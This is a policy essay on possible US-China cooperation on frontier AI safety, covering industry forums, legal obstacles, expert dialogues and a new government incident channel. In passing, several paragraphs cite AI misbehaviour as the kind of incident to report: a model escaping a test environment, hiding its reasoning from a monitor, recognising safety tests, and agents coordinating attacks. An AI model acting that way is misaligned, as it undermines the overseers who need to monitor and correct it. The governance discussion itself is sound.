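The Frontier Model Forum does more than any other venue where companies could agree on rules, but so far only for American companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. Its *Membership* page also lists Amazon and Meta, but its home page named only the four founders in November 2026, so it isn't clear whether Amazon and Meta are still members. Neither page mentions xAI. Without it, the Forum's members account for about 90% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributed to five leading American developers at the end of 2025, or 74% if Meta has left.

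The published membership rules include nothing about nationality. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and it must promise to take part in and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. The remaining rules concern safety. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to the public, publish its guidelines for testing and reducing those risks, support outside evaluation, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release.

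Some Chinese companies already meet part of this list. DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment in November, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. But neither has published guidelines for managing severe risks, so both would fail on that point. A company that wanted to join the Forum could probably write such guidelines within a few months, but members would still have to want to admit it.

That seems unlikely while the Forum's members use it to defend themselves against Chinese companies. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities in frontier models. A year later OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of use, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026). OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. The companies hope to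 recognise the methods and identify who is using them, as security firms do when they exchange data about attackers.

If MiniMax joined the Forum, its fellow members would include companies that share information about accounts they attribute to MiniMax. The Forum could keep this work in a separate American group, but a Chinese member might reasonably suspect that anything it disclosed about its training would reach that group anyway.

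The distillation work is some evidence that fierce rivals will share sensitive information when each expects to gain from it. Roya News cites American officials' estimate that distillation costs the developers billions of dollars a year. A near miss at another company's lab causes them no visible financial loss, so they have less reason to set up a similar system for safety incidents.

The nearest Chinese equivalent is the AIIA, but CAICT runs its secretariat, so an American company that reported an incident to the alliance would more or less be reporting it to a Chinese ministry.

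Linking the two national bodies may be more realistic than creating a single joint one. If three American and seven Chinese developers all dealt with one another directly, they would need 45 separate relationships. If each company reported to its own country's body and the two bodies exchanged reports, 11 would be enough. But either body could soften a report before passing it on, and the companies on the other side would have no way to tell.

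The Frontier Model Forum and CAICT already have tests they could compare. The Forum has published a technical report on "frontier capability assessments", tests of whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, or some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The second version of CAICT's benchmark covers loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Staff from both bodies could go through these tests and note where the same word means different things, without committing anyone to anything.

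American and Chinese companies have worked together on tests in less prominent bodies. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs benchmarks for AI, had people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia on its founding board in 2020. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety benchmark whose 12 categories of hazard include weapons of mass destruction. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a body based in Geneva, published two standards for testing the security of AI models and applications. Ant Group employees wrote one of them, Nvidia and Meta employees helped write the other, and companies from both countries reviewed the drafts.

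These standards mostly cover how a model answers harmful prompts or resists manipulation. They don't specify when a developer should withhold a model, and the companies gave up little by agreeing to them. Still, they show that engineers from Ant Group and Nvidia can agree on the wording of a test without waiting for the US and Chinese presidents to meet.

Deeper cooperation is rare even within one country. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. In 2026 they nearly agreed to test each other's models again. Mutual testing still isn't routine between them, though both are based in San Francisco and belong to the same Forum. Doing the same with DeepSeek would be harder, and it would be lopsided because DeepSeek publishes its weights and Anthropic doesn't.

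### Whether the law would allow a joint body

Antitrust law wouldn't forbid a joint body, but it would limit what the body could decide. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good purpose isn't an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition, so the society couldn't justify the rule by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

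An agreement among OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek not to release models for six months would look uncomfortably like that rule. The companies already face a lawsuit that accuses them of coordinating to slow down. An agreement on how to test whether models help with biological weapons would be much safer legally, because each company could still release whatever it liked. Exchanging warnings would also be much safer. In 2014 the two American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to object to a plan before they carry it out.

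China's Anti-Monopoly Law also bans agreements between competitors to limit output, but exempts some that unify standards or serve the public interest. In practice, a Chinese company that joined a forum with its ministry's approval would face little risk from the antitrust regulator.

Export controls are a bigger obstacle than antitrust, particularly for Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which are on the Entity List. American companies may discuss published information with anyone, including companies on the list. Since 2022, the Commerce Department has also allowed them to share certain less sensitive technology with listed companies to develop standards, and it widened this exception in 2024. A working group that published its results could probably include Z.ai. But a private report explaining how a model escaped from a test environment might contain controlled technology,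 and then the sender would need a licence.

Organisations often respond to this kind of uncertainty by excluding participants. In 2019, soon after the US added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to its Entity List, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams suspended the company. Security teams around the world use the forum to warn one another about attacks, and an AI incident forum would do something very similar.

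Chinese rules also make it harder for companies to share information about security flaws. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The rules forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. So if OpenAI told Alibaba about a serious flaw in Alibaba's software, the ministry would soon know about it. And if Alibaba found an undisclosed flaw in a third company's software, it couldn't give OpenAI the details.

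Microsoft has already restricted a similar channel for this reason. It runs a programme that tells security companies about flaws in its products shortly before making the flaws public. After hackers attacked its SharePoint software in July 2025, Microsoft investigated whether information had leaked from the programme. It then stopped sending sample attack code to participants in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government.

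Together, these laws allow a forum to write definitions and tests in public but restrict private reports on hacking incidents much more tightly. This is unfortunate because hacking is the subject both countries most want information about.

### Meetings of experts

Scientists and former officials can meet more freely than companies, and often have. CnAISDA should be the natural host for such meetings in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on interviews and Chinese-language documents, found that CnAISDA's main purpose is to represent China in international discussions about AI. CnAISDA also shows that China is willing to discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, the setting it traditionally prefers.

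CnAISDA is a network centred on Tsinghua University, which supplies its address and telephone number. Its members include CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last is a body under the industry ministry that had done little on AI before, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to run the network or to speak for economic development alongside the safety experts. The network's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

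These people can carry an idea from a foreign meeting to the Chinese government, which few company executives can do. But when Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in 2025, it had no apparent mandate to test models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, tests models regularly, so CnAISDA would have to bring in CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory if the two met to compare results. CnAISDA also can't make promises on behalf of DeepSeek or Alibaba, because none of its core members is a leading commercial developer.

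The World AI Conference in Shanghai brings companies and officials together every July. In 2026 Xi used it to call for common governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is a good place to announce agreements that others have already negotiated, as CAICT did with the revised safety commitments in 2025. But it lasts only a few days, so companies couldn't use it to report incidents during the rest of the year.

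Chinese and Western experts have also held roughly a dozen unofficial dialogues on AI since 2023. Diplomats call them Track 2 talks when only private citizens take part and Track 1.5 when officials join in a personal capacity. At these talks, staff from Western AI companies have tended to meet experts from state-backed Chinese institutions. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had sent people to two confidential meetings in Geneva in 2023 with experts from Tsinghua and other such institutions. In April 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta attended a conference in Singapore on priorities for safety research, where the Chinese participants included academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

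So American companies have mostly been talking to Chinese professors. This makes some sense, because the professors often advise the Chinese government, and Chinese companies follow the government. It also means the engineers who decide how to test Qwen or Kimi seldom hear directly from the people who do the same work on Claude.

The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has gone furthest in drafting rules. Its participants are mostly prominent scientists, though a few people from Chinese companies attended the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, where participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, take actions that unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its makers about its abilities.

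Those red lines cover similar subjects to the American safety frameworks and the Shanghai framework, so experts in the two countries seem to have similar concerns. But the red lines have the same weakness as the companies' thresholds. Anthropic and Moonshot could interpret "substantially" differently until somebody attaches a test to it, and the scientists who signed can't require either company to run one.

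### Talks between the two governments

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They didn't hold a second round before President Biden left office, but in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

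Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, where they agreed to a new round on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A September 5 report in The Jerusalem Post cited an anonymous source who told Reuters that Washington had floated the idea of asking American and Chinese AI developers to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks involving AI. Washington was also worried that a Chinese developer would eventually build a hacking model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos.

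One person's account is weak evidence, and the same article quoted a White House official who denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September. But China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held their "first dialogue" on AI at about that time, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The phrase "police themselves" also fits the accord that six American companies signed with Trump that month, which left them largely in charge of their own safeguards.

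The proposal would have worked very differently in the two countries. OpenAI could decline a request from Washington, but a Chinese company would probably treat one from Beijing as an order and might share only what the ministry had approved. However, Beijing could get the whole Chinese industry to take part within weeks, while Washington would have trouble keeping even six companies involved for long.

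Beijing doesn't seem to have answered the proposal in public, and its ministries didn't immediately comment when Reuters asked. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent talked about a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, while Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentioned only issues "relating to AI". By then, these accounts no longer mentioned companies.

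At the White House that week, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue between their governments on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the governments to report incidents to each other. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House's fact sheet doesn't define an incident. On September 28, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). That statement welcomes the dialogue as a whole but doesn't address whether companies should take part.

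The two governments have presented the name differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced an "AI dialogue" and didn't use the American term. The difference is harmless in itself, but "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. If the American side took the term literally, it could argue that an accident with an ordinary chatbot or coding agent fell outside the channel.

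The next round was due in November. Nine days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Reuters story *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments would need companies most for this part of the agenda, since companies run most of those tests.

The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 produced less than that. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes notes that the ministry's account doesn't describe any specific mechanism. Neither government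 seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. Officials may have held one quietly, or they may count the summit itself as a session.

The clearest result concerned armed forces. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. If China understands the agreement the same way, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Bessent also thought that competition wouldn't affect it, which is plausible because armies don't compete for customers. A rule about releasing models would be more exposed to competition, since companies can gain customers by releasing them.

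Both governments have also limited how far the talks can go. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its controls on AI chips. In Bessent's view, the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead. China has so far kept the AI talks within its trade negotiations with the United States. This means they are scheduled regularly, but disputes over tariffs or rare earths could easily delay them.

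Wider international bodies are unlikely to fill the gap soon. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The US government objects to global governance, so it is very unlikely to join a Chinese-led body, and without the United States the organisation couldn't connect the two industries.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, suggested a "Manchester Compact" on November 30, 2026, covering human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and the United States and China are both members. Britain also has one of the few government institutes that has tested American and Chinese models side by side. But the institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI, so Beijing may not see it as neutral. Washington has also already asked the G20 to leave AI alone.

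### Arguments about a channel between companies

The US and Chinese governments now have a channel, so companies may not need their own. The main argument for one is speed. When an AI agent starts behaving dangerously, engineers at the company notice first, and they know which version of the model was running and how they stopped it. A warning that goes from OpenAI to a US agency, then to the Chinese government and finally to Alibaba may lose its technical details and take days to arrive, during which an agent can break into many systems.

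Companies could also discuss smaller events. The governments' channel seems to cover threats to national security, so officials might never mention a model that learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor, or a safety test that models had begun to recognise. Other developers could act on this kind of information most easily.

Former American officials told Chow that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is another reason for talking, and it applies to companies too. The officials are probably right, but anyone in Beijing who reads their argument will see that China could learn about the United States in the same way. If each side attends mainly to study the other, both will tell their delegates to reveal as little as possible.

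The most serious objection to a channel between companies is that a useful incident report explains what a model did, and a competitor can learn from that. If OpenAI reported that agents trained in a certain way had begun to coordinate attacks, a careful developer would avoid that method, but a reckless one might try it. An American company would also have to assume that the Chinese government could read whatever it sent. Chinese companies could, with some justification, assume the same about the US government.

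The objection is weaker for some kinds of information. A company can report that a model escaped from a test environment, when it happened, whether the model reached the internet, and what stopped it, without explaining how it escaped. That would be enough to prompt other developers to check their own test environments. Test methods are also fairly safe to share. A channel limited to short notices and test methods would miss some important details, but companies could start it without trusting a competitor with a working attack.

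Some critics would object to even a limited private arrangement. Companies that meet to discuss safety can drift into discussing prices or launch dates. They may also cite the meetings as a reason for legislators to leave them alone, and this worry is fair because Washington itself suggested that they police themselves. Countries without frontier developers have another complaint, since a few companies in two countries would decide what everyone else learns about accidents that could affect them. Publishing most of the notices after a short delay would answer much of this criticism and reduce the legal problems with export controls.

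Others doubt that Chinese companies could speak freely enough for the channel to be useful. Moonshot might want to warn Anthropic about a problem when the ministry wanted to wait. So a company channel probably couldn't work against Beijing's wishes and would need to be authorised under the governments' arrangement. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told ABC News that the notification mechanism sets a precedent that other countries may follow. It could also set a precedent for companies if the two governments listed the developers on each side that may use it and promised not to punish them for good-faith warnings.

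Even then, the channel would include no way to enforce reporting if a company didn't disclose an incident. American developers could stop sending notices to a Chinese company that hid one, and Chinese companies could do the same to an American developer. This penalty is mild, but it wouldn't end the arrangement for everyone else. Anything stronger would require the two governments to act, and they would first have to agree on what an incident is. Trump and Xi have another chance to agree on a definition in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
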